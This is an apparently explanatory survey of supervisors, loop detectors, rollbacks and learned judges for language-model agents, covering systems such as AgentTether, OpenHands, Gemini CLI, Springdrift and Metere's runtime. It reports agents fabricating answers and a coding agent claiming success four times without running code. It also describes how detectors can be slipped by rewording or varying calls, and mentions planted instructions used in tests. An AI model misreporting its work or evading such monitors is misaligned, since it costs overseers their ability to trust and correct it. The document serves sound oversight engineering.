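Loops and broken tools persisted after a retry, so the supervisor escalated them. All five looping runs ended at step 10 with their tasks unfinished; without the supervisor, they would have continued to step 30. The monitor raised no alarm in the five runs with fabricated content, so no repair began.

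Five runs per class are too few to estimate a recovery rate, and the alarm rates changed when Dubey repeated the experiment. But the pattern fits the restart formula, because a lost goal is more likely to be transient than a broken tool is.

### Diagnosis and reminders in AgentTether

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs on a larger and more varied set of tasks. An agent using the model Qwen3.7-max attempted 261 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and failed 123. Each repair method then had up to three more attempts at the failed tasks.

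| Method | Retail (26 failures) | Airline (14) | Banking (83) | All (123) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with no new information | 23 | 8 | 22 | 53 (43%) |
| Retry with the evaluator's assessment | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 (39%) |
| Retry after the agent's own reflection | 23 | 10 | 22 | 55 (45%) |
| Retry with a diagnosis | 24 | 11 | 39 | 74 (60%) |
| Retry with a diagnosis and reminders | 25 | 11 | 49 | 85 (69%) |

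A plain retry recovered 88% of the retail failures but only 27% of the banking ones, where tasks are longer and have stricter rules. An operator therefore can't apply a recovery rate from one kind of task to another. The evaluator's assessment and the agent's own reflection made little difference overall, probably because neither reliably identified the mistake that caused the failure.

To diagnose a run, AgentTether first turns its trace into a graph that links each step to the later steps that depend on it. Two detectors then look for unusual steps. One is a neural network trained on 21,143 successful runs, and the other is a statistical method that compares the steps within a single run. A language model reads the suspicious part of the trace and writes guidance for the next attempt. AgentTether also keeps a separate record of what earlier attempts fixed, so that new guidance builds on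 them.

AgentTether is therefore partly learned, and its results depend heavily on its trained parts. When Zhao and colleagues removed the neural network but kept everything else, the recovery rate fell from 69% to 46%, close to the 43% for a plain retry.

Agents also gradually stop following the guidance, a problem the reminders address. Zhao and colleagues counted how many steps agents took before breaking any instruction in the guidance. Across 173 attempts without reminders, 71% of agents were still following it at step 5 and fewer than half at step 13. In banking, the share fell below half by step 8.

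The supervisor sends reminders when, for example, the agent repeats a call with identical arguments or hasn't carried out an expected correction. In banking, 13 tasks succeeded only with reminders and 3 succeeded only without them. The first group received an average of 11 reminders per task, and the second received 29. In the second group, repeated warnings around a required action may have led the agent to change its plan instead of acting.

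Most successful repairs came early. In banking, the full system recovered 43% of failures on the first retry and 59% within three retries. These figures fit the restart formula if about 40% of failures could not be repaired and each retry of the others succeeded about 72% of the time. Two measurements can't test a formula with two unknowns, but they show that further retries would probably have added little.

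The experiment started with runs that the benchmark had already identified as failures. An operator would instead have to rely on a monitor that misses some failures and flags some healthy runs. The benchmark also determined when a retry had succeeded. Without it, a supervisor with three different answers might be unable to select the correct one.

### Starting again with an empty context

A restart discards the old conversation as well as the failed process. In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, Zhu (2026) argues that this is an advantage specific to language-model agents. A conversation may contain false assumptions and failed attempts, so an agent asked to reflect on it may only repeat the confusion. Zhu proposes loading the last accepted checkpoint and adding outside evidence about the error. The work is a design paper with only small-scale tests.

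*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. Each tool call fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$ in a clean context and with a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$ after a failed attempt. An attempt succeeds only if all *T* calls succeed, so its success rate is

$$p_i=(1-\varepsilon_i)^T.$$

According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), the model fits results from a coding benchmark when $\varepsilon_1$ is 7.1 times $\varepsilon_0$. For example, with a 2% error rate in a clean context, an attempt with ten calls succeeds 82% of the time. If the error rate is 7.1 times higher, at 14.2%, the attempt succeeds only 22% of the time.

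However, a falling success rate doesn't prove that old conversations cause harm. In the restart example above, the rate fell from 30% to 14% without any contamination, because the remaining tasks were harder on average. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare continuing the old conversation with starting a new one on the same tasks.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared giving models the full instructions for a task at once with revealing them in pieces, at most one per turn. The tasks included writing programs and solving maths problems. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models often guessed at missing details early and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers.

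For two of the models, Laban and Hayashi also restated all the pieces at the end of the conversation. They compared this with giving the same pieces together in a new conversation:

| Model | All pieces in a new conversation | All pieces restated in the old conversation | No restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4% | 66.5% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 76.6% | 59.1% |

In the first two columns, the model had all the information in one message before its last answer. The old conversation still lowered the score by 18 and 14 percentage points, even though it had given the model extra chances to answer correctly. Laban and Hayashi advise users to collect their requirements and start a new conversation.

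The experiment differs from an agent restart because the models used no tools and began without information they needed, whereas the invoice agent normally has its full instruction from the start. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, rather than to unreliable models. If they are right, an agent that had a clear instruction throughout might gain less from a new context.

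Newer models may also be less affected. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the approach with models that retrieve documents before answering. Most were still less accurate over several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. With some retrieval methods, combining the conversation into one message eliminated the loss.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested whether the harm comes from the content of old replies or just from the length of the context. A language-model judge found signs that earlier replies had distorted later ones in 59 of 150 conversations with GPT-5.2. When the earlier replies were replaced with neutral text of the same length, all of these problems disappeared. Part of that result may follow from the definition, since a model can't repeat a mistake that is no longer in its context, but it suggests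 that length alone wasn't the cause.

### What to keep after a restart

Restarting an agent with an empty context also discards useful information. *Feedback That Backfires* found that agents using small models often repeat a call they have just seen fail, but notes that clearing the context removes the diagnosis along with the bad example. In follow-up tests, *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that agents had trouble stopping properly when the failed exchange was missing from their context, so its new design keeps the exchange and adds guidance after it.

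Restarting coding agents is more complicated because much of their work is in files. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* gave agents a fresh context but left their workspace unchanged. This cleared up the errors that had ended earlier runs but didn't increase the number of tasks solved, so a contaminated conversation alone didn't explain the failures in this test. The agents may have inherited wrong edits from the workspace.

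Two related systems for long game-playing runs differ in whether a restarted agent keeps its conversation. The supervisor in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) restarts OpenAI's Codex after a crash or 30 minutes without activity. It keeps the files and the game, but opens a new conversation and asks the agent to work out the situation from the files. A later version, in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), normally resumes the saved conversation. Resuming makes sense after a technical failure, because a service error is not evidence of how good the agent's earlier reasoning was.

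An unplanned fresh start can do serious damage because the agent loses the context of its work. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out AI research, Codex sometimes opened a new thread without reporting an error after its internal retries had failed. The developers fixed this with a simple event rule. If a failed turn is followed by a new thread with a different identifier, the supervisor ends the process and resumes the original thread.

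The experiments most support a partial reset. Dubey's rollback kept the facts and discarded the faulty work that followed. For the invoice agent, a supervisor could save the 40 amounts and their sources, discard the agent's failed attempts to add them, and report which check failed. If the process merely crashed, the supervisor could restore the whole conversation.

### Actions that a rollback can't undo

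Because a rollback restores only the agent's context, El Hamraoui and colleagues sort drift into three types that need different repairs:

- If the agent only read information and the cause was temporary, a rollback is enough.
- If the agent only read information but the cause is still there, the agent also needs a warning about it. Otherwise it may read the same misleading document and drift again.
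- If the agent changed anything outside itself, someone has to repair the change before the task can safely continue.

They tested the read-only types on 40 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated email, payment and music apps. Planted instructions made the agent drift from its task, so the results don't show how often accidents would be recoverable. A small language model trained for the job chose the point to roll back to. In the test where the cause of the drift was temporary, an agent using GPT-4o completed about 35% of tasks when undisturbed, none when it drifted and wasn't rolled back, and 27.5% when it drifted and was rolled back.

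When the cause persisted, the same kind of agent completed 35% of tasks after a rollback and a warning, compared with 42.5% when undisturbed. A weaker agent, using GPT-4o-mini, recovered much less of its performance, completing 7.5% of tasks compared with 20% when undisturbed. El Hamraoui and colleagues explain that the weaker agent often failed to use the warning.

The system escalates every case that involves an outside change, so the experiment tested no repairs of such changes. The system still tries to classify each change as reversible or irreversible. A change is irreversible if no available action can restore the previous state with the information on hand, so reversibility can depend on whether the supervisor saved a copy of the old state.

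El Hamraoui and colleagues' trained model was relatively weak at this classification. A language-model judge scored its answers at 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.95 for recognising drifted steps, and the judge might miss an invented method of undoing a change. A hand-written list avoids the problem when the agent has a fixed set of tools, because a designer can decide in advance which tools' effects can be reliably undone.

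*Preventing duplicates.* A restarted agent may repeat an action that already succeeded. Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier and crashes before it receives the confirmation. Its trace contains no successful payment, so the restarted agent may pay again. Many payment services let the sender attach an idempotency key, a unique label for the intended payment. If the service receives the same key twice, it makes only one payment and returns the original result.

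The key has to stay the same after a restart, because the service treats a request with a new key as a new payment. The harness should therefore build the key from the task, such as "batch 114, invoice 17", rather than let the agent invent one for each attempt. If the agent chooses a different amount on its second attempt, perhaps 910 euros instead of 9,100, the service should reject the request as inconsistent so that a person can look into it.

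For tools without such keys, the supervisor can log each action before the call and add the result afterwards. If an entry has no result, the supervisor has to check whether the action took effect, for example by searching sent emails, before it allows a retry.

A supervisor can offset some completed actions with compensating actions, such as a refund for a payment or an opposite entry in the accounts. It usually has to apply these in the reverse order of the original actions. If the agent created a supplier record and then paid that supplier, the supervisor should recover the payment before it deletes the record. Compensation may be incomplete, since a supplier who receives an email correcting an earlier one has still read the first. It can also fail, for example if the supplier refuses to return the money, so the log has to include the compensating actions too.

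Zhu proposes a checkpoint and a second approval before actions that are hard to reverse. A person or a deterministic control could give the approval.

### Where to place checkpoints

Frequent checkpoints save work after a crash but take time to make. In the earlier example, each of 40 invoice reads had a 5% chance of ending the run. With a checkpoint after every *k* reads, the expected number of reads is

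$$\frac{40}{k}\cdot\frac{0.95^{-k}-1}{0.05}.$$

This gives about 42 reads with a checkpoint after every invoice, 47 with one after every five, and 54 with one after every ten. If saving a checkpoint takes as long as reading an invoice, the totals are 82, 55 and 58 units of time, so saving after every five invoices is the fastest of the three. If saving takes almost no time, saving after every invoice is fastest.

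These totals apply to crashes. After a mistake, the latest checkpoint may already contain the error, as with the misread invoice 23. Zhao and colleagues looked for the earliest required step that the agent got wrong in each of 78 banking failures. In 62, this step came before the point of final failure, by up to 26 required steps.

Learned systems also have difficulty finding the right checkpoint. AgentTether's best estimate was typically 5.5 steps from the earliest mistake, compared with 6 for a simple rule based on recency. A supervisor can instead keep several checkpoints and go further back each time a repair fails, though each step back loses more correct work. Candea and colleagues' recovery manager similarly restarts more of the system when a smaller restart fails.

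Actions with effects outside the agent, such as sending an email, limit how far back the supervisor can safely return it. If the invoice agent emails a supplier at step 30 and the supervisor returns it to step 20, the agent may send the email again because its restored context contains no record of the first one. A checkpoint immediately after the email avoids this for later crashes. If the supervisor has to go back further, it should add the log of completed actions to the restored context and block any repeat email to the same supplier about the same invoice number, since the agent might word the email slightly differently.

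## Supervisors in deployed agent systems

The supervisors built into agent products are mostly simpler than the ones in these experiments. They track repeated actions, turns or spending, and respond by warning or stopping the agent.

### What OpenHands counts as a loop

The stuck detector in OpenHands is on by default. It covers the four patterns described earlier and a fifth, repeated context-window errors:

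| Pattern | Alarm after | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same action, same result | 4 times | Agent keeps listing an empty folder |
| Same action, ending in an error | 3 times | Agent keeps trying to read a locked invoice |
| Messages without progress | 3 in a row | Agent keeps announcing that it will now add the amounts |
| Two action-result pairs that alternate | 6 cycles | Agent switches between the same list and the same folder |
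| Context-window errors | Repeated errors (no number given) | Conversation stays too long for the model |

The detector checks only events since the user's last message, so a new message resets the count. It ignores times and identifiers when comparing events. Two actions match only if they have the same tool, content and stated reasoning, so an agent that repeats a command but rewords its reasoning may go undetected.

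Suppose the invoice from a supplier called Nordin is missing. In run A, the agent keeps listing the folder where the invoice should be. In run B, it keeps searching the mailbox, trying a different month each time.

| Step | Run A | Matches | Run B | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List folder: empty | 1 | Search "Nordin", January: nothing | 1 |
| 2 | List folder: empty | 2 | Search "Nordin", February: nothing | 1 |
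| 3 | List folder: empty | 3 | Search "Nordin", March: nothing | 1 |
| 4 | List folder: empty | 4, alarm | Search "Nordin", April: nothing | 1 |

In run B, the agent might then search single weeks and then single days, and the count would stay at 1. After an alarm, OpenHands can halt the run or let the developer's code correct the problem, but it doesn't restart the agent.

### Changing the definition of "the same call"

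By default, OpenRouter's detector treats two calls as matching only if all their inputs are identical, but developers can choose which inputs it compares for each tool. For the mailbox search, a developer could have it compare only the supplier's name, and the four searches in run B would then count as repeats. However, the same setting would falsely flag an agent that had a good reason to search month by month.

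OpenRouter's detector, which is off by default, also checks for repeated text and malformed calls, such as repeated calls with empty input. According to its documentation, the detector misses repetition when the inputs change or when an agent expresses the same idea in different words, and it doesn't count calls that the developer's own code carries out.

Developers can set a separate threshold for each response, from recording the repeated call to blocking it or stopping the run. If the count reaches several thresholds, the strongest response applies. If a developer sets a threshold for blocking but none for stopping, the agent may keep retrying a blocked call until some other limit ends the run. The detector can also switch to a stronger model for one turn, up to a set number of times. After a stop, a new user message lets the agent continue, but the old counts remain, so the detector responds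 quickly if the agent repeats the call.

When an agent repeats a tool call, OpenClaw, another agent platform, first warns, then suppresses the repeated calls, and finally blocks the next round of tool calls. It has an extra guard for the period after the harness shortens a long conversation, when an agent can lose the record of its failed attempts and repeat them. If identical calls persist, the guard reports an error with the tool's name and the number of calls.

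Some harnesses instead choose the response by type of error. The coding agent Kiro CLI, according to its *06 agent loop*, waits before retrying a busy service and shortens the conversation if it has grown too long. After a model timeout, it retries with a suggestion to take smaller steps.

### A repetition rule and a periodic model check

Google's Gemini CLI uses a hand-written rule and a language model to detect loops. The rule checks for consecutive calls to the same tool with the same arguments, according to the description in Koda, a coding agent whose detector is modelled on Gemini CLI's. After the first detection, the agent receives a message telling it to take a step back. The harness stops the run only if it detects a second loop.

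The rule requires consecutive calls, so it would miss an agent that repeats a failed edit but rereads the file before each attempt, as in one of Chen and colleagues' bug reports. OpenRouter's count would still rise if the edits were identical, because other calls in between don't reset it.

The language model in Gemini CLI can catch loops that vary too much for the rule, but each check requires a model call. Pull request 20701 moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and raised the default interval between checks from 3 turns to 10. At the default interval, a 100-turn run would have about 7 checks instead of 24, but a varied loop that begins at turn 5 can now continue for 35 turns before the first check.

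The same change rewrote the model's instructions so that the model overlaps less with the rule. The model now has to compare arguments such as file paths and line numbers. The instructions also make an exception for batch work, because an agent that makes the same edit in thirty files may be doing what the user asked.

### Limits on turns and money

A turn limit would eventually stop both searches for Nordin's invoice. In Anthropic's kit, the limit counts only turns that use tools. The documentation gives an example in which an agent runs failing tests, reads two files, fixes the code and confirms that the tests pass. A limit of two turns would stop this healthy run just before the fix.

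The amount of work in a turn also varies, because the agent can make several calls in one turn. If the invoice agent reads one file per turn, it needs 42 turns for 40 reads, a sum and a write. If it reads ten files per turn, it needs only 6. A limit of 50 turns leaves a small margin for the slower method, but lets an agent using the faster one run for about eight times as many turns as it should need.

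Anthropic recommends a spending limit for agents in production. Once the main agent and its helper agents have together spent the full amount, the kit blocks new helpers and stops those still running in the background. If another user message is waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit, the kit processes that message and restarts the turn count from zero, so the limit doesn't always stop the agent.

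### False alarms from polling and testing

Healthy agents repeat themselves too. The agent in the earlier upload example was polling, which means asking for a job's status at intervals. A coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, and repeats this until they pass. Applied to these cases, the documented rules give different results:

| Healthy behaviour | OpenHands | OpenRouter | Gemini CLI's repetition rule |
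|---|---|---|---|
| Agent polls a build and always receives "in progress" | Alarm at the fourth check | Count rises | Count rises |
| Agent polls a build and receives the time elapsed | No alarm | Count rises | Count rises |
| Agent makes a new edit before each identical test command | No alarm | Count rises | Count resets |

In OpenHands, including the current time in a status message can prevent a false alarm. It would also hide a real problem, because a hung build would still return a different time at each check.

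Developers who use OpenRouter can reduce these false alarms by choosing a weaker response for a tool that often repeats harmlessly. If they only record repeats of the test command, however, the detector will no longer stop an agent that keeps running the same tests without changing anything. A better definition of "the same call" might include a fingerprint of the project's files. A test run after any edit would then count as new, even if the edit was pointless.

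Another solution is for the agent to wait between runs instead of repeating the call throughout one long run. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* describes a command that prompts an agent on a schedule, for example to check a build every two minutes.

A false alarm does less harm if the supervisor warns the agent instead of stopping it, since an agent stopped at its fourth status check on a build may never learn that the build succeeded. The documentation for OpenHands and OpenRouter explains how their detectors count but gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so a developer would have to measure these on healthy runs of the same kind of task.

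### 714 timeouts in 23 days

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system built on Erlang/OTP that runs specialist agents for research, coding and email as supervised processes. One person ran a single copy for 23 days. Brady reports that supervision handled 714 language-model timeouts and several agent crashes without manual intervention. That is about 31 timeouts a day, so the operator would have had to intervene often if each one had stopped the system.

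Brady doesn't break the timeouts down by outcome, so the figure shows that the system kept running but not how many of the interrupted tasks it finished. The log lists 383 of its 494 entries (78%) as successes. A language model wrote these entries after reflecting on the system's own work, so they are weak evidence that the work was correct.

In one group of five assignments, the coding agent returned "succeeded" four times after producing only text, without executing any code. Its process had not crashed, so an OTP supervisor had nothing to restart. The main agent later found the problem by reviewing the records. A deterministic check could have rejected all four results by requiring at least one code execution in the trace.

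In a different kind of failure, a programming error caused a safety check to reject every response the agent tried to send, including one-word acknowledgements. A restart would not have fixed the error because it was in the code, so the operator had to find and correct it.

### Restarting code that a model wrote

In *Wactorz*, Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write small programs that respond to cameras and other sensors. They call these programs agents, but the supervised process is usually ordinary generated code rather than a model running in a loop. Its failures are therefore closer to the crashes that OTP supervisors were designed for.

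When a program crashes in Kasnesis and colleagues' system, the supervisor restarts only that program and restores its saved data. If the program keeps crashing, the supervisor waits longer before each restart, up to an hour. An OTP supervisor would give up after too many crashes, but Kasnesis and colleagues chose to keep trying because an outage in another service usually ends. At the longest delay, a program that always crashes restarts at most 24 times a day. This limits the waste, but no one can tell from the continued restarts alone that the fault is permanent.

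If the code doesn't compile, the system's monitor reports the error to the user instead of restarting the program, because the same code would fail again. If errors recur while the program is running, a language model receives the code and the error message and writes a repair.

In a demonstration, the user asked for a program that counted people on camera and divided the count by zero once it reached 10. The program raised three errors in four seconds. The model then removed the division, and the count continued to 11 and 12. This repair kept the program running but dropped part of what the user had asked for, as Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge. They report no repair rate across models or types of fault.

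### Stopping the agent but not its child processes

Stopping an agent may not stop the programs it started. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, Metere (2026) tested a supervisor for high-performance computing, where agents launch large simulations. Sixteen agents using the open model Gemma 4 shared one computer. Each had to simulate a fluid and report its average pressure.

In an early version, the supervisor's pause and kill signals reached the agent but not its simulation, because the simulation's launcher ran in a separate operating-system session. The supervisor could therefore have reported that the agent had stopped while its simulation kept running. A restarted agent might then have launched a second copy of the simulation.

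The corrected supervisor finds every process descended from the agent before it sends a signal. It searches first because a child process gets a new parent when its old one dies, and the supervisor can then no longer trace it to the agent. To kill the processes, the supervisor first pauses them all and searches again, so that none can start a new process that it would miss. In a later test, it paused all 16 agents and the four simulations then running. All 16 agents later resumed and exited normally.

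*Timeouts.* The agents shared one graphics processor for the language model, so a reply could take several minutes to begin. In one run, the default limit of 120 seconds without output aborted most of the agents' first turns. Metere raised the limit to 900 seconds, which avoids these false alarms but delays the response to a real hang by 13 minutes. The right timeout therefore depends on the task and on how many agents share the model.

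*Wrong answers.* In the final run of the pressure task, the supervisor neither paused nor killed any agent. Ten of the 16 agents reported a pressure, but only five were within 1% of the value in their own simulation's log. The five wrong figures had the expected format, and Metere found them by recalculating each result from the log. Four of the 16 agents had received planted instructions in a security test, but only one of the wrong figures came from that group.

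### The same defect on every run

Restarting an agent can't fix a fault in the software around it. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested monitors on an unfinished system for checking accounting documents. The system treated every document as an invoice, including bank statements and shipping records. One monitor detected the resulting errors in all 220 runs, producing about 46 findings per run with almost no variation.

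The defect also hid smaller errors. Boston and colleagues had inserted a fault, such as a wrong total or a mismatched supplier, into 100 of the runs, but the monitors' findings on these runs were indistinguishable from those on matching runs without the faults.

Another monitor also raised an alarm on every run, because it expected 20 documents and the system processed only 10. The other 10 were hidden files that macOS creates alongside real ones, which the test software had counted as documents. The system that sorts findings by severity sent 243 findings to a person, and 220 of them came from this false alarm.

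A supervisor could use this consistency to avoid pointless restarts. If the same alarm occurs on many different tasks in a row, it could stop restarting the agent and notify a developer. Someone would still have to find out whether the fault was in the agent system or in the monitor, because alarms from both sources were equally persistent in Boston and colleagues' test. The test used synthetic documents and one system with known defects, so it doesn't show how common such defects are in deployed systems.

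### Restarting from saved notes

Some developers restart a coding agent at regular intervals even if nothing has gone wrong. A small script starts the agent with an empty conversation and the same instructions each time. The agent reads the notes and files from the previous session, completes one piece of work, updates the notes and exits. The script then starts the next session.

This keeps the conversation short and limits what a crash can destroy. However, the agent then relies on its notes for memory, and these can also be wrong. If the invoice agent writes that it has finished invoice 31 when it hasn't, every later session may skip that invoice. In the earlier experiment with coding agents, starting a new context in an unchanged workspace didn't increase the number of solved tasks.

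The script also needs a rule for when to stop. For the invoices, it could use the coverage check and attempt limit described earlier instead of relying on a note that reads "done".

### Comparison groups and unnoticed failures

None of the four case reports compares how many tasks agents complete with and without the supervisor. In Springdrift, for example, an ordinary retry after each timeout might have worked as well as OTP supervision. The operator also can't compare the 23-day deployment with an earlier period if the tasks, models or settings changed in between. Brady used seven models and adjusted the safety thresholds during those 23 days.

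An operator could make a fair comparison by randomly assigning tasks to two groups. The supervisor would act on its alarms in the first group and only record what it would have done in the second. In the second group, the operator could also count how many of the runs that the supervisor would have stopped ended in success. OpenRouter's detector already has a record-only setting, and so does the part of Metere's system that approves new simulations.

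Logs also leave out failures that no rule detected and no person noticed. To estimate how common these are, someone has to check a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm, using evidence from outside the agent. If a clerk checks 60 unflagged invoice batches and finds no errors, the true failure rate among all unflagged batches could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a year with 1,000 unflagged batches could leave about 49 wrong totals in the accounts.

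## Supervisors combined with learned monitors

A language model could check unflagged invoice batches for less than a clerk. It can also recognise that an agent has answered the wrong question, which a rule about repeated calls can't. But it costs more than a rule and makes mistakes of its own. Whether it improves a supervisor depends on how the supervisor uses it and whether it makes the same mistakes as the other monitor.

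### Parallel alarms, escalation and advice

Suppose a supervisor has a cheap statistical monitor and a judge, which is a language model that reads a run's trace and decides whether the run is failing. The supervisor can combine them in three ways:

- *Parallel alarms.* Both check every run, and the supervisor flags a run if either raises an alarm.
- *Escalation.* The monitor checks every run, and the judge reads only the runs that the monitor flags. The supervisor acts if the judge agrees.
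- *Advice.* The judge gives an opinion, but a fixed rule decides. For example, the supervisor might always act when the monitor's score exceeds its usual threshold, and act on a score above a lower threshold only if the judge also reports a problem.

In the earlier base-rate example, 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and the monitor detects 60% of failures and flags 5% of healthy runs. Suppose that at the lower threshold it detects 80% and flags 20%, and that the judge, reading a run once, detects 70% and flags 10%. If their errors are independent, the combined detection rates are

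$$D_{\text{parallel}}=1-(1-d_m)(1-d_j),$$

$$D_{\text{escalation}}=d_m d_j,$$

$$D_{\text{advice}}=d_m+(d'_m-d_m)\,d_j,$$

where $d_m$ and $d'_m$ are the monitor's detection rates at the usual and lower thresholds, and $d_j$ is the judge's. The same formulas give the false-alarm rates.

The judge and the monitor may instead share errors, because a run that misleads one may mislead the other. In the extreme case, the judge catches the failing runs with the highest monitor scores and wrongly flags the healthy runs with the highest monitor scores.

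| Arrangement | Judge calls | Detection and false alarms, independent errors | Detection and false alarms, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 0 | 60% and 5% | 60% and 5% |
| Judge alone | 1,000 | 70% and 10% | 70% and 10% |
| Parallel alarms | 1,000 | 88% and 14.5% | 70% and 10% |
| Escalation | 78 | 42% and 0.5% | 60% and 5% |
| Advice | 153 | 74% and 6.5% | 70% and 10% |

When the monitor and the judge make independent errors, escalation catches 21 failures and flags about five healthy runs, compared with 30 failures and about 48 healthy runs for the monitor alone. About four in five of escalation's alarms are therefore correct. When they share errors, the judge confirms every alarm, so the 78 calls to it don't change the result. Parallel alarms then perform no better than the judge alone.

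The judge and the monitor may also miss different failures. Suppose the judge catches all 20 failures that the monitor misses, but only 15 of the 30 that the monitor catches. The judge's detection rate is still 70%, but parallel alarms now catch all 50 failures and escalation catches only 15. Monitors that miss different failures therefore work better in parallel. Escalation works best when both monitors catch the same failures but raise different false alarms.

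These totals assume that the judge reads each run at most once. If it read the trace after each of the 42 steps in the invoice task, judging 1,000 runs would take 42,000 calls.

### An assumed judge and a measured one

Dubey tested escalation in simulated runs with a simulated judge, which was assumed to have a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. Calling the judge only when the statistical monitor flagged a possible problem achieved 82% of the detection that came from judging every step, with 8% of the calls.

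Dubey also tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did much worse. On 161 prompts from recorded runs, it detected 54.8% of failures (95% interval 44% to 65%) and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. When Dubey put these rates into the same simulations, escalation recovered only 43%, but it still used only 6% of the calls needed to judge every step.

One likely reason for the drop is that a judge that reads every step has several chances to catch a failure. If its errors were independent, a judge with a 55% detection rate would miss the same failure five times in a row about 2% of the time, but a supervisor that consulted it once would miss 45% of failures. A supervisor that consulted the assumed judge once would miss only 10%.

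Judging every step also produces more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5.2% per judgement, forty independent judgements would flag 88% of healthy runs, so judging every step isn't necessarily better than judging only after escalation.

Detection rates also differed widely between classes of failure, which the averages don't show. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of cases with corrupted context. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted-context cases on the same dataset. A change of goal may be easy for a judge to recognise because it can compare the agent's actions with its task. Corrupted text may still seem plausible to a language model even though it shifts the statistical monitor's measurements.

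The judge detected goal drift in all 21 cases, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 87% at 95% confidence. The monitor scored perfectly on one dataset but did much worse on others.

Even so, the pattern is a strong argument against requiring the judge to confirm every alarm. On that dataset, confirmation would have reduced detection of corrupted context from 100% to 18%, while parallel alarms would have kept it at 100%. A supervisor could also act directly on alarms from measurements of the tool results and ask the judge about the rest. Dubey's simulated judge had the same detection rate for every class of failure, so the 43% doesn't reflect how a judge's detection rate varies between classes.

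### Rules that decide when a model intervenes

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built a supervisor for systems in which several agents work together. A rule-based filter checks each step without a model call. It brings in a language model in three situations, and each allows different responses:

| Trigger | What the language model can do |
|---|---|
| A tool or program returns an error | Correct the result, advise the agent or start a further check |
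| An agent repeats an inefficient action, such as scrolling down a page | Approve the behaviour or advise the agent |
| A tool returns a very long result | Replace it with a shorter, cleaner version |

The option to approve helps with the false alarms described earlier, such as an agent polling a slow build. Repetition can trigger the rule, and the model then checks whether there is a good reason for it. The model receives the current agent's task and recent actions, along with the history of all the agents.

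Lin and colleagues tested the supervisor on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that often require web searches. A system using GPT-4.1 solved 84 of 165 tasks both with and without supervision. Average token use fell 30%, from 528,000 per task to 371,000. The lower figure includes the supervisor's own use, which was about 15% of the total. Supervision added less than a minute and a half per task.

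They then removed one function at a time. The system solved 79 tasks without error correction, 80 without advice on inefficient behaviour, and 82 without shortening long results. Differences of two to five tasks could easily be due to chance. The effect on cost was clearer. The saving fell from 30% to 16% when the supervisor didn't shorten long results, and rose to 33% when it didn't correct errors. About half of the saving therefore came from shortening results, which has little to do with detecting failures.

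Shortening can also remove useful information. Lin and colleagues found that agents rely on details such as the structure of a web page and signs that text has been cut off, and that cleaning too aggressively can harm performance. If a tool returns half of a sales table, a note that the output is incomplete may be the agent's only clue that rows are missing.

Lin and colleagues compared triggered and routine checks more directly on another agent system, AWorld, which can use a "guard" agent to verify facts at key steps. On 30 GAIA tasks that use many tokens, AWorld solved 7 without the guard, using 155,000 tokens on average. It solved 9 with the guard, using 354,000, and 11 with their supervisor instead, using 224,000. The sample is too small to rank the three on accuracy, but AWorld used 37% fewer tokens with the triggered supervisor than with the guard.

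A filter also limits what the model can catch. The misread invoice 23 produces a short result with no error or repetition, so the filter would never call the model. Gemini CLI's loop check calls a model on a schedule instead of waiting for a trigger.

### Checking figures with code and goals with a model

Kaynar and colleagues use code and a language model to answer different questions. Their first monitor asked a model whether the agent's final answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The model was judging whether figures were correct without any way to verify them.

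In the revised monitor, the code described earlier checks the figures first. If an answer has no value to check, the agent has to restate it.

Only the remaining answers go to the language model, which checks whether the agent answered a materially different question from the one in the task. The model is instructed not to judge the figures or reject an honest report that data was unavailable. Because the agent can revise a rejected answer, a false alarm doesn't necessarily lose a correct result.

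The same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also advises the agent during the run. After the first visible error, the model reviews every later step, along with rule-based counts of repeated calls and consecutive errors. It can intervene up to five times. These reviews used an average of 6.4 calls per run, compared with 11 steps by the agent. The question about goals adds at most one call.

Kaynar and colleagues compared four set-ups on 2,100 runs each, all with injected faults:

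| Set-up | Correct answers | Fabricated answers |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% |
| No monitor, but an instruction to report missing data honestly | 44.9% | 13.7% |
| Monitor without the question about goals | 54.7% | 13.4% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% |

The question about goals therefore raised the rate of correct answers by 1.6 percentage points and reduced fabrication by 2.6 points, a worthwhile improvement for at most one extra call. The effect varied between agents. With the full monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of fabricated answers fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

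The honesty instruction, which needs no monitor, reduced fabrication almost as much as the monitor without the goal question. The monitor's main advantage was that it also raised the share of correct answers. Some of that gain may come from the advice during the run, which Kaynar and colleagues didn't test separately from the code.

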